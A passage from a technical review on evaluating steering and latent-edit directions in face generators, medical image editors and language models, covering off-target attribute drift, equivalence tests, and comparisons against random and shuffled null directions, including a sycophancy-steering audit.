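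The evidence that curved structure matters is mixed. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) compared straight steering with steering along a curved path, using artificial data on spheres of known curvature. The curved path worked better when curvature was high, and it also generally worked better on two small language models. Their direct estimate of curvature in real activations is less convincing. They trained an autoencoder, which compresses activations into short codes, and divided the distance along its learned surface by the straight-line distance between the codes. The ratio was often well above 1, but an autoencoder that merely stretched a flat space would produce that too.

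*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives how output probabilities change with steering strength in a simplified language model where each concept is a separate set of words. As strength increases, the probability of the whole target concept follows an S-shaped curve, while the probability of most individual words in it rises to a peak and then falls as a few others take over. In experiments on eleven real models, the curves for whole concepts were mostly S-shaped. The exceptions included cases where punctuation became the most likely output. A classifier's score for blond hair could also rise and then fall, if the classifier was trained on golden blond and lost confidence as the hair turned nearly white.

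Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that at very large strengths, a standard language model's output stops depending on the prompt, so the curve goes flat. The plateau shows what the direction produces by itself.

A fitted curve can be misleading if the model's output breaks down at high strengths. In one of Pinto's tests, on OLMo-2-7B, the response rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, where the output was no longer coherent. Pinto's usual S-shaped fit followed the fall instead of the rise and put the midpoint at 37, after the collapse. By this fit, the strength needed seemed to be 20 units higher when the model worked as a tool-using agent than in ordinary chat. Reading off where the response crossed one half made it about 3.6 units lower, and Pinto excluded the case.

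Discarding broken outputs shrinks the sample and can bias the results. Pinto fitted the curves only to coherent responses, which left 8 usable pairs out of about 200 at one strength. If the faces that remain usable after a long move are mostly those that were easy to turn blond, average blondness can rise because the others have dropped out. Researchers should therefore report how many faces remain at each strength, and also plot the curve for only the faces that remain usable at every strength.

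## Do unrelated attributes stay the same?

Moving an embedding along a direction can make hair blonder at every step while also making faces younger and more feminine. In that case, "blond hair" is a poor name for the direction. Researchers can check for this by scoring the off-target attributes on the same decoded images they used to score the target attribute. It is harder to determine where an off-target change comes from and how small it must be to be negligible.

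### Editing one attribute and measuring the others

Shen and colleagues set the pattern for this check in *InterFaceGAN*. They studied pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses in face generators, including PGGAN, in four steps:

1. They generated 500,000 faces from random vectors and scored each one with a classifier trained on CelebA.
2. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and used 70% of them to fit a flat boundary between the two sets.
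3. They took the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary as the attribute's direction.
4. They moved 2,000 faces along each direction in turn and scored the results for all five attributes, which they call re-scoring.

In PGGAN, the boundaries correctly classified over 95% of the extreme faces not used to fit them. On the 480,000 less extreme faces, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose.

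Re-scoring fills a table with one row for each edited attribute and one column for each measured attribute. Ideally, each edit changes its own score and leaves the other four near zero. This is the age row for PGGAN, where a positive gender score means male:

| Edited attribute | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

Making faces older raised the male score by 0.35, which is 70% of the rise in the age score. Pose, smile and eyeglasses hardly changed. But adding eyeglasses raised the age score a lot, so the effect of an age edit on eyeglasses is a poor guide to the effect of an eyeglasses edit on age.

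Shen and colleagues used the same classifier to find the directions and to score the edits, so the rise in the target score is weak evidence that a direction matches its attribute. The scores for the other attributes are more informative, because the fitting did not force them to change.

### Why directions overlap

Shen and colleagues explain the side effects with a linear model. If each score is proportional to the vector's distance from that attribute's boundary, then

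s = ΛNᵀz

where z is the generator's random vector, s is the list of scores, the columns of N are the unit directions n₁, n₂ and so on, and Λ is a diagonal matrix whose entries λ₁, λ₂ and so on give each score's sensitivity to movement. The entries of z are independent and have variance 1, so the covariance matrix of the scores is

Σ = ΛNᵀNΛ

The entry for attributes i and j is λᵢλⱼ(nᵢ·nⱼ). Dividing it by the two standard deviations, λᵢ and λⱼ, leaves nᵢ·nⱼ. According to the model, then, the correlation between two scores across random faces should equal the cosine between their directions. Shen and colleagues measured both in PGGAN:

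| Pair | Cosine between directions | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Pose and smile | −0.04 | −0.01 |

The agreement is good. The correlations are slightly weaker, as they would be if the classifier added some random error to each score.

The model also predicts that moving a face by α along nᵢ changes the score for another attribute j by αλⱼ(nᵢ·nⱼ). If all the λs were equal, an edit that raised the age score by 0.50 would raise the male score by 0.25 and the eyeglasses score by 0.19. The measured changes were 0.35 and 0.08, so the cosines are a better guide to which attributes will change than to how much they will change.

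The cosine between two directions is the same whichever one the researcher edits, so it can't explain the asymmetry between age and eyeglasses. Different values of λ could explain it, and so could the scale of the scores, which are presumably probabilities. Few PGGAN faces wear glasses, so most start with an eyeglasses probability near 0, which would hide part of any rise. Reporting the re-scoring table in logits would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

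### Removing the overlap

If two directions overlap, a researcher can subtract the shared part. To change attribute 1 without changing attribute 2, Shen and colleagues move the face along

n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂

Suppose n₁·n₂ = 0.4. The new vector is n₁ − 0.4n₂. Its dot product with n₂ is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so in the linear model attribute 2 stays the same. Its length is √(1 − 0.4²) = 0.92. When it is rescaled to length 1, its dot product with n₁ is also 0.92, so each step changes the target attribute 92% as much as before. Steps must be 9% longer to produce the same change. With n₁·n₂ = 0.9, the length would be only 0.44 and steps would have to be 2.3 times as long, which could take the face outside the region where the generator works well.

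To hold several attributes fixed, the researcher has to subtract the projection onto all of their directions jointly. If those directions overlap, as age and gender do, subtracting the projections one at a time brings back some of the overlap already removed. With the PGGAN cosines, an eyeglasses direction made perpendicular to both age and gender keeps 84% of its length, so the correction removes little of it.

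In Shen and colleagues' pictures, the original age direction tends to turn women into men as it ages them, while the projected direction ages them without changing their gender. However, projection protects only the attributes that the researcher names. When Shen and colleagues added eyeglasses while holding age and gender fixed, one face's hair blended into the background. They suggest adding a background direction to those held fixed.

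Projection also makes a flat curve less informative. If a researcher uses a classifier to help find the gender direction and then removes that direction, the same classifier's gender score should stay flat almost by construction. A different classifier or human raters would give a fairer test.

Projection fails in StyleGAN's second latent space, usually called W. Almost all the directions that Shen and colleagues fitted there were already at right angles to each other, so projection changed them very little. Yet moving a face along the age direction still added eyeglasses. This means either that the eyeglasses score doesn't vary linearly in W or that the fitted eyeglasses direction isn't the one along which glasses appear. Shen and colleagues think that StyleGAN learned age and glasses as a single coupled style. Projection did separate the two attributes in StyleGAN's first latent space,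 where their directions overlapped.

A cosine near zero between two attribute directions doesn't show that the attributes are independent, so a researcher still has to decode the moved faces and score them. *LatRef-Diff* (2026) reports that several newer editing methods still often alter eyeglasses when they make a face older.

### Comparing side effects fairly

A weak edit has weak side effects, so comparing two directions requires equal changes in the target. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu and colleagues built this into a measure called Attribute Dependency. They started with generated faces that showed little of the target attribute and searched for the strength at which each method changed the target's logit by a set amount, between 0.25 and 1 standard deviations. Then they computed

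mean-AD = average over faces of (1/k) Σ Δlᵢ/σ(lᵢ)

where the sum runs over the k off-target attributes, Δlᵢ is the size of the change in attribute i's logit, and σ(lᵢ) is that logit's standard deviation over 500,000 generated faces. A second version, max-AD, replaces the average over attributes with the largest single change.

Mean-AD and max-AD detect different problems. If one of 30 off-target attributes changes by 1.5 standard deviations and the others by 0.05, mean-AD is about 0.10, the same as if all 30 had changed by 0.10. Max-AD is 1.5 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. But max-AD also reflects whichever classifier is noisiest on each face, so it is above zero even when no attribute has changed.

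Wu and colleagues compared their single-number controls with InterFaceGAN and with GANSpace, which finds directions by principal component analysis. They edited gender, grey hair and lipstick on the same 3,000 faces. Their controls had the lowest mean-AD for all three attributes over the whole range of strengths, and also the lowest max-AD. The difference is also visible in the pictures, where InterFaceGAN's grey-hair edit added wrinkles and GANSpace's lipstick edit changed how light the face was.

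The comparison leaves out faces for which the search couldn't reach the required change, so it doesn't measure side effects on the faces that are hardest to edit. It also counts every change to a non-target attribute as a fault, although some are reasonable, such as gaining or losing a beard when apparent gender changes.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, used a related measure on diffusion models. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a diffusion model's internal activations. To link each attribute to a few of its units, they trained a linear map from the units to edits, with CLIP judging how well each edited picture matched a written description of the attribute. To test a link, they edited faces from CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version of CelebA, using only the single best unit. Their Editing Precision Ratio (EPR) is

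EPR = average change in the target's logit / average change in the off-target logits

Both changes are absolute values. An EPR of 1 means the target changed no more than a typical unrelated attribute. The table gives results for 32 photographs per attribute. The boundary method, like InterFaceGAN, uses a direction perpendicular to a fitted boundary. The last column gives the ArcFace similarity between the original face and the face edited with CASL.

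| Target | EPR, reconstruction without an edit | EPR, boundary method | EPR, CASL | Identity similarity, CASL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.68 | 1.23 | 4.47 | 0.57 |
| Beards | 0.76 | 1.17 | 2.16 | 0.56 |
| Young | 0.77 | 1.41 | 1.82 | 0.39 |
| Blond Hair | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Big Nose | 0.21 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 0.76 |

CASL had the highest EPR of the six editing methods for every attribute, but its EPR for blond hair was only 1.386, meaning that the blond-hair logit changed about 1.4 times as much as the average off-target logit. For big noses, the ratio was close to 1. CASL's lead over the next-best method was also small for some attributes. The runner-up for blond hair scored 1.302, and both methods had reported spreads of more than 1.

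Unlike Wu and colleagues, He and colleagues didn't put the logits on a common scale, so an attribute whose logits vary little gets a low EPR even if the edit is clean. They also compared edited faces with the original photographs, so reconstruction errors count towards both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. They do report the effect of reconstruction alone.

A ratio also can't show that anything stayed the same. When He and colleagues strengthened the smile edit, the target and off-target changes grew together, so the EPR stayed nearly constant. They take this as a sign that the unit is specific to smiling, but it also means that a stronger smile came with proportionally larger side effects.

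### Three causes of an off-target change

Suppose a traversal makes hair blonder and the classifier's score for Young also rises. The network may have learned to associate blond hair with youth from its training photographs. It may instead be able to change hair colour without changing age, but the researcher's direction mixes the two. Or the faces may look no younger, and the classifier is wrong.

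There is good evidence that generators learn correlations from their data. Shen and colleagues found nearly the same correlations between attributes in PGGAN's faces as in its training photographs, where older men are more likely to wear glasses. Correlations also differ between datasets, as smiling and gender were unrelated in CelebA-HQ but correlated in FFHQ, which was used to train StyleGAN.

A direction that mixes attributes is easiest to spot by comparing several directions for the same attribute. *Interactively Assessing Disentanglement in GANs* (Jeong, Liu and Berger, 2022) compared two smile directions in StyleGAN, one fitted to a classifier's labels and the other found without labels. The labelled direction changed smiling more consistently, but it also gave some people glasses, which the unlabelled direction did not. Since StyleGAN could add a smile without adding glasses, the fault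 lay in the labelled direction.

Such mixing may be common. *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (2025) compared people's judgements with probes, small models trained to read attributes from a network's activations. In some of Stable Diffusion's feature maps, far more pairs of attributes were entangled in the probes' weights but separate in people's judgements than the reverse.

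Classifiers can produce a false side effect because they learn correlations too, as with the lipstick classifier that responds to femininity. Each of the three causes predicts something that the others don't:

| Cause | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Correlated training data | People see the side effect, it appears along every direction that changes the target, and it shrinks in a network trained on balanced data |
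| Mixed direction | People see the side effect, but a projected or refitted direction changes the target without it |
| Biased classifier | People see no side effect, and the off-target score also rises in matched photographs that differ only in the target |

It makes sense to first ask people whether they can see the change, because this takes little effort and a change nobody can see doesn't need correcting. The next step is to try other directions, and the last is to retrain the network, which takes a lot of computation. With a face-recognition embedding, the researcher should also try a second decoder, in case the first one added the side effect. The causes can also occur together. For example, CelebA's correlations may have shaped the generator, the direction and the classifier in the same study.

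A study of chest X-rays shows how hard it is to separate them with classifier scores alone. *Beyond Target Scores* (Zhou, 2026) used diffusion models to add pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to 240 X-rays in 20 steps. A classifier scored the effusion and 14 other findings at each step. When the only requirement was to raise the effusion score, the edits also changed other findings, and the changes were largest for those most strongly correlated with effusion in the unedited X-rays. Oedema and lung opacity were strongly correlated with effusion, and fractures hardly at all.

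Zhou takes this pattern as evidence that the model learned the correlations in hospital data. But those correlations came from the same classifier's scores. If the classifier tends to mistake effusion for oedema, its scores for the two conditions will be correlated in real X-rays and will rise together even during an edit that adds only effusion.

Penalising off-target changes lowered the median drift, Zhou's measure of how far the other findings moved, from 0.46 to 0.20. The effusion score still changed almost as steadily, with a rank correlation of 0.88 instead of 0.90. This suggests that the original edits could have been more selective. However, the penalty used the same classifier scores as the evaluation, so some improvement was guaranteed. The absolute figures are also doubtful, because Zhou defines drift as a difference between probabilities, which can't exceed 1, yet reports 90th-percentile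 values of 1.30 and 1.55 for two other editors.

One of Zhou's controls would be useful for faces. Zhou added an opaque patch to an X-ray in a place where pleural fluid would not collect. The opacity scores rose and the effusion score stayed largely unchanged, so the classifier could distinguish at least those two. The equivalent for faces would be to recolour the hair in real photographs and check whether the score for Young changes.

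The other control was an artificial model in which the true factors were known and the effusion score was

effusion score = z_eff + ρz_inf

Here z_eff is the true amount of effusion, z_inf is an unrelated infection, and ρ sets the classifier's bias. With ρ = 0, the editor changed only the effusion. As ρ increased, it added more infection, because that also raised the classifier's score. So a direction found with a biased classifier can actually change unrelated attributes. Human raters would see these changes and reasonably attribute them to the direction, although the classifier's bias caused them.

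### Showing that an attribute is stable

A significance test doesn't show whether an unrelated attribute changed enough to matter. With few faces, a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a large change, because the confidence interval can include both zero and a change that anyone would notice. A change too small to matter can also be highly significant if the test uses enough faces.

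An equivalence test checks whether an unrelated attribute stays about the same as embeddings move along the direction. The researcher first sets a margin δ, the largest change that would not matter. The attribute counts as stable only if the data rule out both a rise of δ or more and a fall of δ or more. Testing each of these at the 5% level is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the average change lies entirely between −δ and δ.

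In these invented examples, the unit is the standard deviation of the attribute's logits, the margin is 0.2, and the changes vary between faces with a standard deviation of 0.8:

| Faces | Average change | 90% confidence interval | Significantly different from zero at the 5% level? | Stable within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | −0.11 to 0.51 | No | Not shown |
| 200 | 0.02 | −0.07 to 0.11 | No | Yes |
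| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.10 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.26 to 0.34 | Yes | No |

A significance test gives the same answer for the first two rows, although only the second is evidence of stability.

The margin should be chosen independently of the test. It could be the smallest logit change that raters notice in pairs of pictures. The researcher also has to apply it at a strength where the target has clearly changed, because an off-target change of 0.2 standard deviations is minor if the target has moved by 2, but not if it has moved by 0.25. Zhou's requirements include a limit on off-target changes, but Zhou used it to constrain the editor. To test a direction, the researcher would apply such a limit to the results.

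We can claim that a whole list of attributes is stable only if every one of them passes. We don't need to correct for multiple tests, because a longer list makes it less likely that all of them pass by luck. But we do need more faces. In the example above, about 140 faces give an 80% chance that one unchanged attribute passes. For 30 unchanged attributes with independent errors, we need about 300 faces for an 80% chance that they all pass.

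The average can also hide side effects that differ between faces. Jeong and colleagues fitted a slope for every attribute on every face. In one example, they moved three faces along the same youth direction. One only became younger, another's smile changed as well, and the third lost its glasses. Along a "pale skin" direction, smiles faded mainly in one cluster of young-looking faces. If a direction adds glasses to some faces and removes them from as many others, the average change is zero and the attribute passes the equivalence test. The researcher should also report the share of faces whose individual change exceeds the margin. Classifier noise will push some faces over it, so the researcher should compare that share with the share among near-identical copies of the unmoved faces.

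### Choosing the attributes in advance

A researcher who picks the off-target attributes after seeing the curves can leave out the ones that changed. Zhou chose the 14 findings beforehand. They included some that often accompany effusion, such as an enlarged heart, and others that served as warning signs, such as fractures and medical devices. Adding fluid should not add a fracture, so a rise in the fracture score would suggest a problem with the image itself. In a test of blond hair, a necktie or a hat could serve as a warning sign.

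The list should also show which attributes are allowed to change. Jeong and colleagues found that a smile direction raised the scores for high cheekbones and narrow eyes, as expected from the way smiling changes a face. Grey hair is part of looking old, so an age direction that did not change it would be strange. But an age direction need not add glasses, since people can age without them.

Zhou draws a related distinction between simulation and control. A realistic simulation of ageing might well add glasses, because older people wear them more often. A test of what a direction stands for checks control, meaning whether age can change while glasses stay the same. An editing method that fails this test could still be useful for making realistic pictures of older people.

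### Identity and image quality

Checking a long list of attributes can still miss a change in the person's identity. Shen and colleagues measured identity change on a scale where 0 means none. Age edits scored 0.53 in PGGAN and 0.28 in StyleGAN's W space, while eyeglasses edits scored 0.55 and 0.37. In a similar check, Wu and colleagues found that their controls changed identity less than InterFaceGAN or GANSpace did. He and colleagues' results show why this check is needed. Among CASL's edits, the Young edit had a higher EPR than the Blond Hair edit but preserved identity much less well (0.39 against 0.69). Reconstruction without an edit scored 0.94, so the decoder explains little of the loss.

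Like other side effects, a loss of identity is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the edit. *TransEditor* (2022) divides the accumulated change in identity by the amount of editing. *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) reports the two side by side. In its tests on faces, the editor DragFlow had the highest identity similarity (0.98) but scored 0.55 for matching the requested change. UltraEdit-SD scored 0.89 for identity and 0.74 for the change. DragFlow moves regions of a picture and protects everything outside them, so its high identity score partly reflects how little it changed.

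When testing a direction in a face-recognition embedding, an independent recogniser or human raters should judge whether the identity has stayed the same. Moving the embedding lowers the similarity measured by the original recogniser, whatever attribute the direction represents.

Image quality needs its own check. In Zhou's study, an editor that followed text instructions distorted ribs, which the classifier had no label for. Zhou notes that such damage may go undetected unless it triggers a label such as Fracture. In the study's human check, two radiology trainees ranked edited X-rays by severity, which tests the target attribute but not whether the rest of the image stayed intact.

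Jeong and colleagues looked for changes that nobody had thought to list. They recorded the generator's internal activations at each step of a traversal, took the differences between neighbouring steps, and placed faces with similar differences close together on a map. Along the Young direction, one group of faces divided according to artefacts around the eyes and mouth, which none of the attribute classifiers was designed to detect. Someone still has to look at the pictures to identify the change, but the map narrows down which ones to look at.

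## Comparison with random and shuffled directions

Null directions show how much change results from moving an embedding the same distance in an arbitrary direction. A researcher builds many of them, moves embeddings along each one, and records the range of effects using the same decoder and classifier as for the real direction. The real direction should have a larger effect than nearly all of the null directions.

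A nonzero change in an attribute score isn't enough to show that a direction corresponds to that attribute, because moving along almost any direction changes a smooth score slightly, and any disturbance can push the decoder towards its generic face. Neither Serna nor Todorov and colleagues tested random or shuffled directions on face-recognition embeddings, so the best evidence comes from image generators and, more recently, language models.

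### Early comparisons in image generators

Voynov and Babenko compared their learned directions with random directions and with coordinate directions, each of which changes a single entry of the latent vector. For each direction, eleven assessors looked at its effect on ten starting images and judged whether it was interpretable. The human rating is the share of their verdicts that were positive. The automatic measure is how often the second network correctly identified the direction of a move from the images.

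| Images | Human rating: random | Human rating: coordinate | Human rating: learned | Automatic: random | Automatic: coordinate | Automatic: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Anime faces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

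Learned directions scored highest in every row, but for celebrity faces people found random directions interpretable almost as often (0.29 against 0.30). The automatic measure shows a much wider gap there, but it favours learned directions because Voynov and Babenko trained them to be easy for the network to identify. They kept the random directions fixed and trained only the network. A network can also identify changes that people can't name. For anime faces, it identified 85% of the moves along random directions, but the assessors found none of those directions interpretable.

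Even random directions can have a recognisable effect. In the ImageNet generator, 84% of the random directions that people found interpretable changed the picture's geometry, always by zooming. Some attributes are evidently easier to change by accident than others, so each attribute needs its own null range. A rise of 0.5 logits might be unusual for hats but ordinary for face size.

### Three kinds of null direction

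Luo and colleagues made the most careful comparison so far, in their *STEERCHECK* audit. They examined a direction meant to make the language model Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, that is, less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. For each pair of opposed answers, they subtracted the activation for the sycophantic answer from the activation for the truthful one to get a difference dᵢ. The real direction is the average of these differences. They compared it with three families of null directions:

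| Family | Construction | What it shares with the real direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw every entry from a normal distribution | Nothing but the number of dimensions |
| Main subspace | Randomly combine the eight directions along which activations vary most | It lies where the model's activations vary |
| Shuffled | Reverse each difference dᵢ with probability one half, then average | The same examples and the same method |

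A random vector mostly points into parts of the space where activations hardly vary, so beating it may be easy. The main subspace makes the comparison harder. The shuffled family removes only the consistent link between the examples and their labels:

v = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ

where n is the number of pairs and each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

A hair direction computed as a difference between group means can be compared with one computed after assigning the labels "blond" and "not blond" at random. All photographs of the same person should get the same label. For a direction like Serna's, which is the average of one group, a natural null is the average of a randomly chosen group with the same number of people. This comparison would show how much of the traversal comes from features that all faces share.

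*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV, which measures how often a small move along a concept's direction, such as "striped", raises an image classifier's score for a class, such as "zebra". To check that the direction was meaningful, the method recomputed it against different random examples, typically 500 times, and used a t-test to see whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports that this test had a false positive rate of 100% on the concepts the paper examined, while a comparison with shuffled labels had a rate of 0%.

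The paper argues that this happens because the t-test underestimates how much null directions vary. The number of runs probably matters too. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that averaging over s runs divides the variance by s, so 500 runs shrink the standard error about 22-fold and make even a trivial departure from 0.5 statistically significant. Using more examples per run may not fix the problem, since *α-TCAV* (2026) finds that this stabilises the direction but not necessarily the score computed from it.

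### Matching the size of the push

To make the comparison fair, researchers usually give every direction the same length, but equal lengths can disturb a network by very different amounts. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had the language model Gemma 4 write stories while they pushed its activations along a learned direction or a random one of equal length. At the two greatest strengths, pushing either way along the learned direction made all 30 stories incoherent, while none of the stories written under the random direction became incoherent.

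Luo and colleagues instead matched directions by how much they changed the model's output on unrelated prompts. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model gives the possible next words probabilities p without steering and q with it, then

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

where the sum runs over all the words. It is 0 if steering changes nothing. Turning an even choice between two words into a 71:29 choice gives about 0.1. For every direction, real or null, Luo and colleagues searched for the strength at which the average divergence fell between 0.09 and 0.11. They used only the unrelated prompts for this, so they couldn't tune the strength to favour the sycophancy score.

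For small steps, the average divergence κ after a move of strength c along v is approximately

κ ≈ ½c²(vᵀFv)

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction. Doubling the step therefore quadruples the divergence. Solving for c and multiplying by v·∇s, the rate at which the target score s changes along v, gives

change in score ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

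With κ fixed, a direction's effect depends on how much it changes the target relative to how much it disturbs everything else. Suppose two directions both have v·∇s = 1, but vᵀFv is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. Steps of equal length change the score equally, but when the steps are scaled to equal divergence, the step along the second direction is half as long and changes the score half as much.

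The formula is only a rough guide at the audit's step size. Luo and colleagues also built directions with known cosines to the score's gradient. Raising the cosine from 0.02 to 0.20 should multiply the effect by about ten if sensitivity stays the same, but the measured effect rose only from 1.70 to 4.27.

The idea could carry over to images with one change. A language model can answer prompts that have nothing to do with sycophancy, but there is no face on which hair colour or baldness is irrelevant. The matching would therefore have to use unrelated attributes in place of unrelated inputs. If the classifier gives off-target attribute j a probability pⱼ on the inversion and qⱼ on the moved face, a researcher could add up

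Σ [pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ) + (1 − pⱼ) log((1 − pⱼ)/(1 − qⱼ))]

over the off-target attributes and scale each direction until the average reaches a fixed value. This ignores changes for which there is no classifier and counts correlated attributes more than once. A general measure of visual difference outside the hair would avoid both problems, though it would also count harmless changes in the background.

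Some null directions might reach the fixed value only after a step far outside the range of real embeddings, so the researcher should set a maximum step in advance and report how many directions reach that maximum. When matching step lengths on a sphere, it is better to match the angle than the slerp fraction. A half-step of slerp towards a group's direction moves a face embedding by 39° if its cosine with that direction is 0.2, but a half-step towards a random direction typically moves it by about 45°.

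### The results of the audit

The sycophancy score was the difference between the logits of the truthful and the sycophantic answer, averaged over 128 questions. The real direction raised it by 4.23. Luo and colleagues ran 320 null directions from each family, or 960 in all:

| Family | 95th percentile of effects | Null directions that did at least as well | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosines with the real direction |
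|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.014 |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.338 |
| Shuffled | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 0.577 |

The p-value before adjustment is

p = (1 + number of null directions that did at least as well) / (1 + number of null directions)

which is 1/321 for random directions and 5/321 for shuffled ones. Holm's method then corrects for making three comparisons, multiplying the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, and never letting an adjusted value fall below the one before it. Luo and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.01. The real direction's average effect therefore passed against random directions and the main subspace, and failed against shuffled directions. The failure was narrow, and the same result would have passed at the common threshold of 0.05.

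The number of null directions limits how small a p-value can be. Luo and colleagues first used 100 per family, so the adjusted p-value could not be lower than 3/101, or about 0.03. No direction could have passed at the 0.01 level, so they had to run more null directions.

The complete test also required that the questions on which steering worked worst do better than they did under null directions. Luo and colleagues measured this by the seventh-lowest change among the 128 questions, which was −1.50 logits, so at least seven questions had moved 1.5 logits or more the wrong way. This result failed against all three families of null directions, so the complete test failed. However, they hadn't established how large an effect this part of the test could detect, so the failure may partly reflect a lack of statistical power.

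To check that the test could be passed, Luo and colleagues tried a direction for a much plainer behaviour, continuing an English text in French. This direction passed a version of the complete test with more null directions and more items, in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A direction for removing toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these passes held under a stricter analysis that allowed the assumption behind the shuffling to be slightly wrong.

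### Why shuffled directions resemble the original

All four shuffled directions that beat the real one were poor controls because they were near-copies of it, with cosine similarities between 0.80 and 0.93. About a quarter of all the shuffled directions had cosine similarities to the real one above 0.5.

In the extreme case where every difference dᵢ is the same vector d, reversing some of them at random and averaging still gives a multiple of d. Once rescaled to the required size, the shuffled direction is either the real direction or its opposite.

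In general, let u be the unit vector along the real direction, and let pᵢ = dᵢ·u be the part of each difference that lies along it. The part of the shuffled vector along u is (1/n) Σ εᵢpᵢ. Its average is zero because the signs are random, and its standard deviation is rms(p)/√n, where rms is the root mean square. The random signs also make the differences' contributions at right angles on average, so the whole shuffled vector has a length of about rms(‖d‖)/√n. Dividing one by the other cancels √n:

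standard deviation of the cosine ≈ A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

A is high when the individual differences point along a common line. In this audit A was 0.606, close to the measured spread of 0.577. Collecting more pairs doesn't lower A. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the simulated spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, so the problem wasn't confined to one layer. All the models came from the Qwen family, though.

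Braun found that steering works better when the individual differences agree with their average. But this agreement also raises A, so the better a single direction describes the data, the more its shuffled versions resemble it.

Failing against shuffled directions therefore doesn't show that a direction is meaningless. The p-value answers a narrower question, which is how often random reversals would do as well if it made no difference which answer in a pair was the truthful one. The failure does count against treating this exact vector as the one that controls sycophancy. Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 null directions by their cosine with the real one:

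| Average cosine with the real direction | Average effect | Share of the real direction's effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.4 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 2.3 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 3.1 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 3.6 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 4.1 | 97% |

A direction with a cosine of only 0.30 produced nearly three-quarters of the effect. The three families differ in more than their cosines, so the table shows a pattern but doesn't prove its cause. Still, many different directions would have looked successful.

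Discarding the shuffled directions that resemble the original would make the test easier to pass and remove the justification for its p-value. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting A and the cosines next to the result, which requires no further model runs.

The problem should be milder for most face directions. When the blond and non-blond photographs show different people, the same derivation applies, but each embedding's deviation from the overall mean replaces dᵢ, and most of that deviation reflects identity. If the hair direction accounts for 1% of total variance, A is √0.01 = 0.1, and near-copies will be very rare. If each pair of photographs shows the same person and differs only in hair colour, A could be as high as in the language model.

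### Random directions with effects of their own

In the same audit, random directions raised the sycophancy score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real direction's effect. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so their effects would cancel if the response were purely linear. The disturbance itself must therefore have raised the score.

Moving the activation forwards along the real direction changed the score by 4.23, and moving it backwards changed it by −3.90. Half the difference between these changes, 4.07, depends on which way the activation moved, and half their sum, 0.17, does not. Researchers who only move faces forwards could easily confuse these two effects.

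Jung and colleagues ran into a similar effect with another language model, OLMo-3.1-32B. They had trained a linear classifier to predict from the model's activations whether the next event in a story would change the relationships between characters. They then pushed the model along the classifier's direction and counted the share of such social events in 100 stories per condition. The comparison was one random direction at right angles to it. These are the changes in percentage points:

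| Strength | Random against no push | Forwards against no push | Backwards against no push | Forwards against random | Backwards against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −6.6 | +17.1 | −24.4 | +23.7 | −17.8 |
| 32 | −7.8 | +26.1 | −32.7 | +33.9 | −24.9 |

The learned direction clearly had a larger effect than the random one. It seems better at removing social events than at adding them when the baseline is no push, but better at adding them when the baseline is the random push.

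Jung and colleagues used a single random direction, which they acknowledge is a limited control. We can't tell from it whether any disturbance would have reduced social events or whether this vector happened to. Pushing the opposite way along the same vector would have helped, because a reduction both ways would suggest that disturbance in general was the cause.

The pilot with Gemma shows how easily a one-sided test can mislead. At a strength of 8, most of the stories became incoherent. Pushing backwards lowered the share of social events by 13.9 points, as intended, but pushing forwards also lowered it, by 11.7 points.

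### Learned directions that clearly beat their controls

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reports a more favourable result for steering. Raj tested directions for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. After fixing 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, Raj measured how much each one changed the probability of the intended answer on new questions. The average gain was 0.124, or 12.4 percentage points. Each combination had 20 null directions of each kind, and these figures combine the four models:

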